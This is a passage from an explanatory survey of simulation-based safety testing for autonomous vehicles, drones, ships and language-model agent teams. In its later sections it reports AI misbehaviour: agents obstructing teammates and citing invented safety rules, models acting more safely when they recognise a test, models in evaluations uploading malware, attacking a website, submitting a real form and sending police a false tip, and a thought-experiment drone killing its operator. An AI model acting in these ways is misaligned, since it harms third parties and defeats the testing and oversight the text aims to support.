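*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driving and added sensor noise. A simulated car approaches a crossing at 25 miles an hour. At each step, the search chooses six numbers for each pedestrian: the acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of speed and the error in its measurement of position, each along and across the road. A tracking filter smooths the measurements before the driving software uses them.

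The researchers tried three starting situations and two search methods, tree search and deep reinforcement learning. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes the state of the simulation as input and outputs the next disturbances. In the table, a "step" is one call to the simulator, and a score closer to zero means a collision is more likely.

| Situation | Tree search: steps | Tree search: score | Tree search: score without noise | Neural network: steps | Neural network: score |
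|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the lane | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 2 metres further back | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

The neural network found more probable collisions than tree search did in all three situations. The paper states that the network always needed less than 1 per cent of the steps tree search needed, but in the second situation it needed 43 per cent. For tree search, the researchers multiplied the average for one search by 100 to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second situation took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, far fewer than the network.

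Sensor noise contributed little to these collisions. The likelihood depended mostly on the pedestrians' movements, and the best solutions had almost no noise. Tree search did worse partly because it could not reduce the noise to exactly zero, and many tiny errors added up over the run. Setting these errors to zero afterwards improved its score in the first situation from −131 to −71.

The driving software was also known to ignore anyone who was not yet in the road. In the second situation, the car would hit a pedestrian who just kept walking, which is why the score was so close to zero. Random sampling would probably have found that collision quickly too. Koren and colleagues blamed the car in this situation and suggested that it should watch for people beyond the kerb. They blamed the pedestrian in the other two, where the pedestrian had turned towards the car. The study shows that the search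 can find likely collisions in a simple setting, but its results are a poor guide to how much noise a car can tolerate.

### Unavoidable crashes and repeated failures

These searches often find crashes that no driver could have prevented, because the score rewards any collision. They also tend to find the same failure repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried to solve both problems by changing the score.

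To exclude unavoidable crashes, a new score used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that defines a safe distance and the proper response when a car gets closer than that. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision found with the original score. With the new score, it had responded improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, which is a much more useful result for an engineer than a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car.

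To avoid repeats, the search included a bonus for failures that differed from those already found. Difference was measured by dividing each path into the same number of segments and averaging the distance between matching segments. The test used two cars and two pedestrians, and each search returned 25 failures.

| Type of failure | Original score | With a bonus for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
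| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The bonus revealed two new types of failure, but most of the results were still of the old type. The researchers tested the two changes separately and left testing them together for later work.

Filtering by blame can also remove too much. If a swimmer surfaces under the drone when it is too low to stop, the collision is unavoidable, but a slower descent might have prevented it. Engineers who discard every such case may overlook that fix. It makes more sense to report these crashes separately and work out how much earlier the system would have had to act.

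Other methods spread their tests more widely. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading test cases evenly when the hardest tasks, which testers naturally try first, expose no failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) looks for failures that are likely and different from one another. It combines many runs on a stand-in that is easier to run, such as a simulator, with a few tests on the target system, and corrects the stand-in's predictions where their results differ. In driving, robot-arm and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

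### Rain that misleads a lidar

*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the search to perception software that detected vehicles in lidar scans, tracked them with a Kalman filter and predicted their paths. The goal was to cause errors in other vehicles' estimated positions or predicted paths, rather than a crash.

In a first demonstration, the search could delete lidar points from a single vehicle. Each deletion had a probability of 0.1, so the most likely failure was the one with the fewest deletions. The search found that removing 15 points at one moment turned the vehicle's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees, and the software predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. An existing attack on object detectors, which works on each scan separately, removed 112 points spread over every moment.

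The main experiment used 123 real 20-second driving scenes recorded in clear weather, with simulated rain added. A failure was a lost vehicle, a position error of more than 2 metres, or a predicted path that ended more than 15 metres from the truth. The table shows the share of scenes in which each method found a failure.

| Rain | Random search | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy (20 to 40 mm an hour) | 25.1% | 51.2% |
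| Light (5 to 15 mm an hour) | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| Light, counting only wrong predictions | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The attack on object detectors found failures in 69.1 per cent of scenes, but it did so by deleting a larger share of the points on each vehicle, in ways that rain is unlikely to reproduce. It found no prediction failures, because the software cannot mispredict the path of a vehicle it has not detected.

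Adaptive stress testing outperformed random search, but by less in light rain. The comparison also somewhat overstates its advantage, because both methods had the same number of attempts but adaptive stress testing took 90 minutes per scene and random search took 60. The scenes were recordings, so the car could not react to what it wrongly perceived. In one scene, simulated rain made a neighbouring car seem to turn into the car's lane. This error could cause needless hard braking, but the experiment could not show whether it would.

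### Ships, and a search that stops working

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used the method on a simulated ship with collision-avoidance software. The search steered two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints, with a limit on how sharply the course could bend. Controlling their rudders from moment to moment instead tends to produce frantic and unrealistic courses.

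The search had access to only part of the simulator's state, so the researchers compared a learning program that retains information from earlier observations with two that do not. They trained each program five times on the same 100 traffic situations, and each run took at least about five days on 64 processor cores.

| Learning program | Average share of situations with a collision | Range over five runs | Average training time |
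|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO, with memory | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO, the same method without memory | 65.2% | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
| Soft actor-critic, without memory | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

Memory made the results more consistent, but five runs are too few to show that it raised the average, since the difference of 1.6 points is smaller than the spread between runs. The results include no random search for comparison, so it is unclear how much the training achieved. The avoidance software was also an easy target because it could respond to only one ship at a time, a flaw the researchers knew about, and always responded by turning to starboard at half throttle. The score rewarded the other ships for steering towards an interception, so they behaved somewhat like attackers, and 66.8 per cent is not an estimate of collision risk in ordinary traffic.

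Testers need to retrain or restart the search whenever the system changes, because an outdated search can make the new version look safer than it is. One trained search caused collisions in 68 per cent of situations, but only 19 per cent after the researchers changed the avoidance software to turn to port. After further training on both versions, the search caused collisions in 55 per cent of situations with either one, so most of the apparent improvement had come from the outdated test.

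### What "likeliest" depends on

Which failure a search finds most likely depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Suppose the drone descends too far if its rangefinder reads two standard deviations too high for 20 readings in a row. If the noise model treats the errors as independent, each reading multiplies the likelihood by e⁻², giving the whole sequence a relative likelihood of e⁻⁴⁰. If the model draws one bias for the whole flight, the same 20 errors have a relative likelihood of e⁻². The fault would therefore rank near the top of a search that used the second model, but would appear practically impossible in one that used the first.

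The same problem affects models of people. In Koren and colleagues' study, the average pedestrian holds a steady course whatever the car does, but the researchers note that a real person's movements could depend on where the car is and whether the person is paying attention. In some of Lee and colleagues' simulated near collisions, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. The researchers judged these events even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive an earlier warning of nearby traffic that the simulator left out.

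Even if the estimated probability of a failure is wrong, the software still failed under that sequence of disturbances, and an engineer can study why. Testers can also repeat the search with several plausible noise models, such as independent errors, a lasting bias and bursts of missing readings. A failure that ranks high under all of them deserves attention first. If the ranking changes completely from one model to another, testers need better sensor recordings more than a longer search.

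### Scenarios written by language models

A search cannot find a failure if nobody has modelled its cause, such as the wake of a rescue boat. Language models may help by suggesting what else to model. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which language models would do this and much of the surrounding work.

A developer describes the test's purpose, and a language model turns the description into a structured scenario that lists the mission's goals, the surroundings, other moving actors and the conditions meant to challenge the vehicle. A second component translates the scenario into commands for a particular simulator and runs it. The system records the vehicle's behaviour and changes in its surroundings, and a language model uses this record to suggest why a run failed and what to try next.

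The paper's example is a drone that tracks a missing person in a forested canyon. If the drone loses the person near dense foliage while there are gusts and a weak satellite signal, the system would propose variations, such as stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of signal. These could help separate the causes, because if the drone still loses the person in calm air, the problem is probably the foliage or the signal.

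So far this is a design, and the paper reports no tests of it. It states that automation can reduce validation effort by 50 to 80 per cent, but that figure comes from initial interviews with practitioners. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a language model may misread a scenario, invent an explanation or settle on one cause when there were several. They want every explanation to cite specific times and signals in the record, and a developer to review every proposal.

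A scenario from a language model also comes without a probability, so on its own it can only help with falsification. Agrawal and colleagues say they have not yet solved two further problems, how to choose the next test on a limited budget and how to tell when there is enough evidence to stop.

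## What do simulations show about AI agents and the people who supervise them?

Language models can make the decisions during a mission as well as suggest tests. Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan (2026) built a system in which language models turn an operator's plain-language instructions into commands for several search drones, and tested it in simulation and in live flights.

Agents built on language models are harder to simulate than an ordinary autopilot. Engineers can replay an ordinary program's failure by reusing the random seed, but a language model may respond differently each time to the same situation. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), ten simulated drones flew each test ten times from an identical start, in clear weather, so that only the model's output could vary. Agents may also have roles with conflicting aims, and one may do its own job in a way that harms the mission.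 This is a form of goal-alignment risk, one of the five categories that Salmon and colleagues identified on paper. The supervisor may be simulated too, because recruiting real operators for thousands of runs is expensive.

### Three agents with conflicting roles

*Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness*, a conference abstract by Volkova, describes a testbed for these problems. Three language-model agents carry out a drone reconnaissance mission together. The Pilot acts, the Navigator enforces constraints, and the Photographer must take the required pictures. The best position for a picture may break one of the Navigator's constraints, so the roles can conflict even when every agent does its job.

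The testbed uses Concordia, a simulation library inspired by tabletop role-playing games. A program called the Simulation Master maintains the true state of the world, as a game master would. The agents observe that state, look up operational doctrine in a document collection, and submit their actions through an isolated interface. The testbed logs every event.

Each experiment compares two groups of sessions that differ in a single factor. The factors belong to three families.

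| Family | Factors |
|---|---|
| AI agents | Autonomy, adaptability, robustness, safety alignment |
| Human operator | Expertise, situational awareness, vigilance, trust in the AI |
| Environment | Engine, navigation, communication, payload, fuel |

The testbed scores each session in ten risk categories, in four stages.

1. It searches the log for events that count as risks, such as an anomaly that nobody noticed.
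2. It rates each one low, medium, high or critical.
3. It adds them up, giving more weight to the severe ones.
4. It converts the total into a normalised score for the session.

The choice of weights can determine which session looks worse. Suppose one session has a single critical event and another has eight low ones. If the four levels, from low to critical, have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first session scores 4 and the second scores 8. If the weights are 1, 3, 10 and 30, the first scores 30 and the second still scores 8. The abstract doesn't give the weights or the normalisation formula.

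Volkova tested 22 cells, or combinations of conditions, and states that three of them "reached significance testing".

| Factor | Risk category | Change in risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel level | Missed anomaly | −160.7% | below 0.001 |
| Fuel level | Inadequate supervision | +54.7% | below 0.001 |
| Communication status | Inadequate supervision | −8.0% | below 0.01 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect. Among 22 tests of factors that have no effect, about one will fall below 0.05 by chance. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of about 0.0023. Both fuel results meet this limit, but the communication result may not. If Volkova tested only three cells, and did not choose them because their differences looked large, the limit is about 0.017 and all three results meet it.

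### What a reduction of 160.7 per cent could mean

An ordinary risk score cannot fall by more than 100 per cent without going below zero, so the figure must depend on how Volkova normalised the scores or calculated the percentage. Three possible calculations give very different results.

| Possible calculation | Example scores | Ordinary reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference divided by the lower score | 26.07 and 10 | 62% |
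| Difference divided by the average of the two | 91.8 and 10 | 89% |
| Difference divided by the first score, on a scale that goes below zero | 10 and −6.07 | Undefined |

The abstract also leaves out which fuel level lowered the risk. If it was low fuel, the risk may have fallen because the flights were shorter. A drone that flies for 5 minutes instead of 20 passes about a quarter as many anomalies, so it will miss fewer of them even if the agents are no more attentive. Dividing the number of missed anomalies by the number the simulator presented would separate the effect of shorter flights from that of more attentive agents.

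The communication result also doesn't specify whether a working link or a broken one reduced inadequate supervision by 8 per cent. If it was a working link, the effect is small but in the expected direction. If it was a broken link, the scoring may be at fault, because an operator who receives no messages leaves fewer supervision errors in the log. An engineer needs to know which it was to write a rule about lost links.

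Volkova concludes that no single change makes the system safer in every respect. The result for fuel supports this, since fuel lowered one risk and raised the other. She adds that autonomy, safety alignment and operator expertise also had opposite effects on the two risks, but none of these is among the three reported results. When a factor has no real effect, its estimated effect is positive or negative by chance, so two independent estimates will have opposite signs half the time.

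All the results come from Gemma-4, part of Google's family of relatively small open models. Stronger models may cooperate better. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a limited resource such as a fish stock. Only the most advanced of the fifteen models tested kept the resource going, while smaller or open models failed after the first few cycles.

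The abstract cites "Cohen et al., 2026" for the interaction risks it studies. This is probably a paper on negotiation that Volkova co-wrote. That paper does not involve drones or fill these gaps.

### Following the route while blocking a teammate

Volkova also describes over-optimisation, in which agents chose efficient but unsafe routes and disregarded the Navigator's constraints. In what she calls passive-aggressive compliance, agents followed the route but positioned themselves so that a teammate could not do its job, sometimes citing safety rules that did not exist.

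The second is harder to detect. A pilot agent in the valley could fly every leg of the approved route on the side where trees hide the roofs from the camera. It would score perfectly for following the route, and only a count of the roofs photographed would show the problem. Testers can also check each safety rule an agent cites against the list of real ones.

Volkova attributes both behaviours to conflicting objectives, since nobody programmed the agents to obstruct one another. But a weak model might also position the drone badly because it fails to keep track of the camera's requirements. Testers could separate these explanations by giving all three agents the same team objective and repeating the mission. If the obstruction continues, conflicting objectives are not the main cause. The abstract reports neither such a comparison nor how often each behaviour occurred.

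### Injecting failures into a team of agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, advises organisations that control all the agents in a team. It starts from the premise that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe as a group. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws the same conclusion from real cases, including one in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

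Reid and colleagues recommend breaking parts of the simulated system. The table applies their suggestions to a team of agents that runs the valley search.

| Injected failure | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communication | The agent that reads images cannot reach the pilot agent | Whether the pilot agent waits or guesses |
| Broken tool | The map service returns an error | Whether an agent invents the missing terrain height |
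| Withheld information | Only one agent receives the rescue helicopter's position | How long it takes to pass the position on |
| Contradictory goals | One agent must save battery and another must search every roof | Roofs missed and charge left |
| Malfunctioning agent | One agent reports every roof as empty | How many agents repeat the false report |

Experiments suggest that it matters to test how a group of agents copes with uncooperative or malicious members. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) put uncooperative agents into GovSim. Cooperative teams kept the shared resource stable for all 12 rounds, while teams with uncooperative strategies exhausted it within one to seven rounds. In *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025), malicious members badly disrupted the formation of ten simulated drones steered by language models. A defence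 that filtered out inconsistent signals kept the formation close to normal.

Communication between language models can also fail even when every message arrives on time. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid describes it as "stable" after an outage, and the agent that informs the public takes this to mean that the problem is over. To catch such an error, a tester can ask the second agent to describe the situation, then compare its answer with the simulator's true state. The tester can also ask each agent to predict what its teammates will do next, then count the wrong predictions.

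An agent's explanation of its action may not reflect how the model produced that action, so the explanation cannot replace a record of what happened. That record should come from the simulator. Anthropic has published case studies of agents working against their instructions, including by altering records and mislabelling a transcript.

Copies of one model may share weaknesses. If five agents each overlook a power line 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five overlook it once in 100,000 cases. If they are identical copies that fail on the same images, all five overlook it 10 per cent of the time. Testers can measure how often the agents fail together by giving them all the same difficult images and comparing their mistakes.

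Reid and colleagues advise testers to configure the agents exactly as they will be used, because a reworded instruction or a new tool effectively creates a different agent. They also suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. For example, a rate of 2 per cent and a factor of five give 10 per cent. If no run fails, any factor gives zero, so it is safer to multiply the upper limit of the failure rate. By the rule of three, that limit is about 1 per cent after 300 independent runs, and a factor of five raises it to about 5 per cent. The choice of factor is a matter of judgement. The guidance illustrates its methods with invented cases and does not test whether these methods predict failures in use.

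### Can a language model stand in for the supervisor?

Volkova's testbed simulates the operator's vigilance and trust, so testers can vary both, but the results depend on whether the simulated operator reacts as a person would.

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people with real ones in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, which is probably the paper Volkova cites. They ran 2,000 conversations between an AI agent and a simulated person, then had 290 real people talk to AI agents set up in the same way. Some of them negotiated a salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. Others dealt with an agent that had a reason to hide something, such as a sales agent that earned more by leaving out a product's drawbacks.

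In the simulated salary negotiations, the person's personality had the largest effect on the outcome. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered more, especially whether it showed some of its reasoning. In the sales conversations, a language model scored the agent's truthfulness. Showing the reasoning lowered that score with simulated customers and raised it with real ones, but the real customers rated the agent as less truthful when it showed its reasoning.

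A designer who relied on the simulated customers would therefore have got the direction of one effect wrong. However, 265 of the 290 participants scored high on agreeableness, which made any effect of that trait hard to detect. The analysis also compared the strengths of effects without testing their statistical significance. The study is a reason to check simulated operators against real ones, but supervising a drone differs from negotiating a salary, so its results cannot be used to predict how large the error would be.

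### Simulated crews and a real accident

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulated crew with the real control room crew in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, who held to a wrong diagnosis for about 138 minutes. Three language-model agents played crew members with different levels of authority. The simulation presented the events of the accident in 15 rounds of about 10 minutes each, and the agents discussed them in turn.

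A separate program measured how long the crew took to find the right diagnosis or action, how far it suppressed dissent, how many of its procedural decisions were wrong, and how strongly it held to its first interpretation. A run passed only if it fell within the historical range on all four measures. Of 30 runs, 23 produced complete scores and 10 of those passed. The average delay in the passing runs was 134.8 minutes, 2.3 per cent below the real delay. In a similar test based on the 1986 Chernobyl accident, 10 of 19 complete runs passed.

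However, the researchers had partly built this agreement into the simulation. After each round, a hidden moderator compared the agents' behaviour with the historical record. If an agent had diagnosed the problem too early or challenged a superior more than the real person had, the moderator privately told it to change course in the next round. The moderator was active in every run. Its corrections of agents that reasoned better than the real crew were concentrated in rounds 9 to 12, which end at about 120 minutes, and the simulated crews found the answer soon afterwards. In all 23 complete runs the delay was between 130 and 140 minutes, a range no wider than one round, so the simulation's clock could not reliably measure an error as small as 2.3 per cent.

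The agents also had the names of the real operators, and the model may have learned about both accidents from its training data. A stronger test would use an unpublished exercise from a training simulator and would not give any moderator the outcome.

The pilot runs without the moderator may be more useful to someone planning a drone mission. The agents in those runs tended to find the right diagnosis much earlier than the real crew and to challenge their superiors more readily. A simulated drone operator like this would notice frozen video sooner than a tired person does, so the simulation would underestimate the risk. Engineers can measure real operators' reaction times in a few dozen sessions, then check that the simulated operator reproduces them before using it in thousands of runs.

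### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, described an apparent simulation at a conference in London. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused permission, so the drone killed the operator. After the Air Force trained it not to do this, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

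No such simulation took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports that Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run such a simulation. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, although Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

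The thought experiment depends on whether the drone can fire without approval, which the story leaves out. If it cannot, killing the operator or destroying the tower does not help it, because no approval can then arrive. The attack helps only if the system treats no reply as approval. A simulation can test for this by cutting the link before a decision and recording whether the system proceeds. The search drone should not descend if it receives no reply.

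The story also shows the weakness of a points penalty. Taking away points for killing the operator does not discourage other ways of stopping the operator's commands, such as attacking the tower. The War Zone asked why the designers would not block such attacks outright.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike an ordinary autopilot, a language model may recognise that it is in a simulation, and its behaviour may then be a poor guide to what it would do on a mission. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, reports evidence that models are more likely to avoid harmful behaviour when they take a situation to be an evaluation. In some tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts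 of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this recognition, harmful behaviour became more common.

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1 per cent of the runs it recognises as tests and in 6 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of the runs, the testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6, or 2 per cent. On real missions that it believes are real, the rate will be 6 per cent. More test runs would reduce the random error in the measured rate but would not close this gap.

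Testers can compare versions of a scenario that differ only in how artificial they look, for example by replacing round coordinates and placeholder names with details from real missions. A difference in the model's behaviour would show that recognising a simulation affects how it acts. If there is no difference, the model may have recognised both versions as simulations or neither, so the comparison cannot rule out this effect.

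Mistaking a real environment for a simulation can also be dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an incident in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. One model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

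### Sealing the simulated world

The connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic reported further cases in which models had acted on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. After the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form. Another model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder while generating example tasks for web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

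Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, moved some tests offline and abandoned others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. A second safeguard is to monitor the agent from outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to leave a test environment or for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic later tried its detection tools on the cases in the October report, they blocked all of them, but catching a workaround that nobody has seen before is harder.

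The same danger applies to drones, because a simulated autopilot can accept the same commands as a real one. If an agent has access to both, a test command sent to the wrong network address could reach an aircraft in flight. Telling the agent that everything is simulated doesn't prevent this, so engineers should remove every route from the test network to real vehicles, radios and public services. They also have to supply working copies of whatever the mission needs, such as maps, weather reports and the form for requesting a helicopter. A missing copy makes the test less realistic and may help the agent recognise that it is being tested.

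## How do simulation results become guardrails?

When a simulation exposes a failure, engineers can sometimes fix the cause, for example by giving the state estimator a better model of the rangefinder. Often they cannot, because the cause is a ridge, a gust or a neural network whose errors nobody can predict, so they add a guardrail instead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using tests to identify failure modes and set thresholds, mathematical verification to supply the properties the system must keep, and an onboard monitor to enforce the thresholds and properties during the mission.

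| Failure in simulation | Kind of constraint | Example for the search drone |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails only in the worst conditions | Limit on conditions, speed or distance | No take-off in wind above 12 m/s |
| A sensor reports something that cannot be true | Plausibility check | Stop descending if two height sensors disagree by more than a metre |
| A sensor drifts and nothing on board reveals it | Redundancy | Add a height sensor that works differently |
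| Messages stop or arrive late | Timeout and lost-link behaviour | Hover after 2 s of silence, fly home after 10 s |
| The system makes a poor choice that a person would have caught | Limit on actions without approval | No descent unless the operator has seen a recent image |
| A complex program occasionally gives a dangerous command | Runtime monitor with a trusted backup | A simple program takes over and brakes |

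Some constraints apply to the operators and their screens, such as the alert filter that resulted from the Valkyrie study. One failure can also suggest several constraints. If a drone hits power lines because it brakes too late, it could fly more slowly, detect the lines from further away or stop on its own, and a short calculation shows how much each change would help.

### A speed limit, worked through

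Suppose the drone detects a wire at range R while flying at speed v. It travels v·t during the delay t before braking starts, and v²/(2a) while it brakes at a. Both distances have to fit within the detection range, less an allowance for range error. A common allowance is three standard deviations, 3σ:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ R − 3σ

Let the drone brake at 4 m/s², with a range of 40 metres, an error of 2 metres and a delay of 0.3 seconds.

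1. The available distance is 40 − 3 × 2 = 34 metres.
2. The condition becomes 0.3v + v²/8 ≤ 34, or v² + 2.4v − 272 ≤ 0.
3. The largest speed that satisfies it is (−2.4 + √(2.4² + 4 × 272))/2, or about 15.3 m/s.

If the decision to stop comes from the ground, over a link that can drop out for two seconds, the delay rises to 2.3 seconds and the speed limit drops to about 9.7 m/s. The drone's usual 10 m/s would be too fast, because the drone would travel 23 metres before braking and another 12.5 metres while braking, 35.5 metres in total. The table compares the possible remedies.

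| Change | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| None: the decision comes over the link | 9.7 m/s |
| Braking improves from 4 to 5 m/s² | 10.2 m/s |
| Range error falls from 2 metres to 1 | 10.3 m/s |
| Detection range grows from 40 to 50 metres | 11.7 m/s |
| The drone decides on board | 15.3 m/s |

The alternative guardrail to flying slowly is therefore to move the decision on board, which with these figures helps far more than better brakes or a better sensor. Stopping in time then depends on the onboard detection software, so testers have to examine what it misses.

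Engineers take the formula's inputs from simulation, but they should not use averages. The delay should come from the slow end of the recorded delays. If the range errors are Gaussian, the allowance of 3σ is too small about once in 740 detections. Because σ does not include a constant bias, engineers have to subtract another 2 metres if the sensor always reads 2 metres too far, which lowers the onboard limit to 14.8 m/s. They can then simulate flights just below and just above the limit. Collisions below it would mean that the formula omits something, such as the time the drone needs to tilt before it can brake.

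PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, applies the same arithmetic to geofences, the virtual boundaries around a flight area. The ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it. A newer option adds an inner boundary, where the drone might stop and hover, so the outer one can trigger a harsher response, such as shutting off the controls and opening a parachute. For a multicopter, the manual sets the gap between the two at v²/(2a) or more, plus room for tailwind, position error and the delay in tilting to brake.

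### Timeouts and lost links

A lost-link rule needs an action and a timeout, which is how long the silence must last before the drone reacts. PX4's actions, from mildest to most severe, are to warn, hold position, fly home, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. By default, the drone holds position for a set time before taking most of the stronger actions, which gives the link time to recover and the operator time to intervene.

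The timeout is a compromise between needless reactions and late ones. The table uses the link from the earlier example, which loses a tenth of its messages in bursts that average two seconds.

| Timeout | Times it expires in a 20-minute flight | Distance flown at 10 m/s before the drone reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 23 | 20 m |
| 5 s | 5 | 50 m |
| 10 s | 0.3 | 100 m |

If the drone flew home after two seconds without a signal, it would usually turn back within the first few minutes. If it waited ten seconds before reacting, it could fly 100 metres with nobody able to stop it. A two-stage rule avoids both problems by making the drone hover after two seconds and fly home after ten. It would hover for less than a minute of the flight in total, because most signal gaps that reach two seconds end soon afterwards.

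That result depends on communication gaps ending at random. A drone that hovers behind a ridge stays in the radio shadow, so waiting doesn't restore contact and it flies home every time. It would do better to fly back along its track to the last place where it had contact, but a simulation with only random gaps would favour hovering.

The action also has to suit the place where the drone is flying. When several failures occur at once, PX4 takes the most severe of the configured actions. If a drone is set to fly home when it loses the remote control and to land when it loses the ground station, it will land when it loses both. In the flooded valley, it may land in the water. PX4 provides a simulation of this logic, so engineers can try combinations of failures before a flight.

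Swarms need more options, because there may not be room for every drone to land. ASSURE's *Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), the final report of the A51 project, funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends a hierarchy of responses for a swarm under attack or in difficulty. The swarm would first hover or land. If that is impractical, it would switch to stored settings that suit the situation, then to slower flight or a simpler way of keeping together. The report suggests exploring, as a last resort, drones that can tolerate light bumps.

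### Comparing sensors

PX4 can react when the positions from two satellite receivers differ for two seconds by more than the default limits of 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically. These limits have to be wide enough that ordinary scatter doesn't trigger them. If two height sensors each have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.7 metres. A threshold of three standard deviations is then 2.1 metres, so a single comparison would miss the rangefinder's two-metre offset more than half the time. Averaging 25 independent readings from each sensor first would reduce the threshold to about 0.4 metres and make the offset easy to detect.

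When two sensors disagree, their readings do not show which one is wrong, so the safe response is usually to stop descending. Both can also be wrong when they agree. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that identical copies share design faults, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes engineering, nuclear engineers have reached a similar conclusion about software. Among failures that strike several systems at once, they worry most about those caused by a fault common to every copy. On the drone, a second laser rangefinder would lose its pulse over the same patch of water as the first, but the water would not affect an air-pressure sensor in this way.

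### What the system may do without approval

An approval rule has to limit what a person can ask for as well as what the machine can do alone, because people also act on bad information. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) treats an operator's spoken, gestured or on-screen command as a request. In the paper's example limits, "go left" moves the drone at most a metre, "go down" at most half a metre, and no request can take it more than 5 metres from a recorded anchor point. The software rejects a request if the operator's meaning or the drone's position is too uncertain, or if its data about nearby drones is too old. It shortens a movement that would end too close to the terrain. The paper reports only an initial laboratory test with voice and screen commands.

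The search drone needs a similar limit on the age of the image on which an approval is based, because its one-second rule covers only the approval itself.

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is when a drone may change its search plan without asking. In its system, CAIRN, a language model interprets clues that drones find while searching for a missing person. The model is useful but inconsistent. Told that a lost cyclist had a red bike, it once dismissed a damaged blue bike as irrelevant and another time accepted it as a clue.

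CAIRN keeps a probability for each of five search strategies. The first guardrail uses the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is low when one strategy is much more likely than the others and high when several are about equally likely.

| Strategy | Clear favourite | No favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Search the region around the last known point | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Waterways | 0.12 | 0.22 |
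| Trails | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Shelters | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Contours of the terrain | 0.05 | 0.12 |
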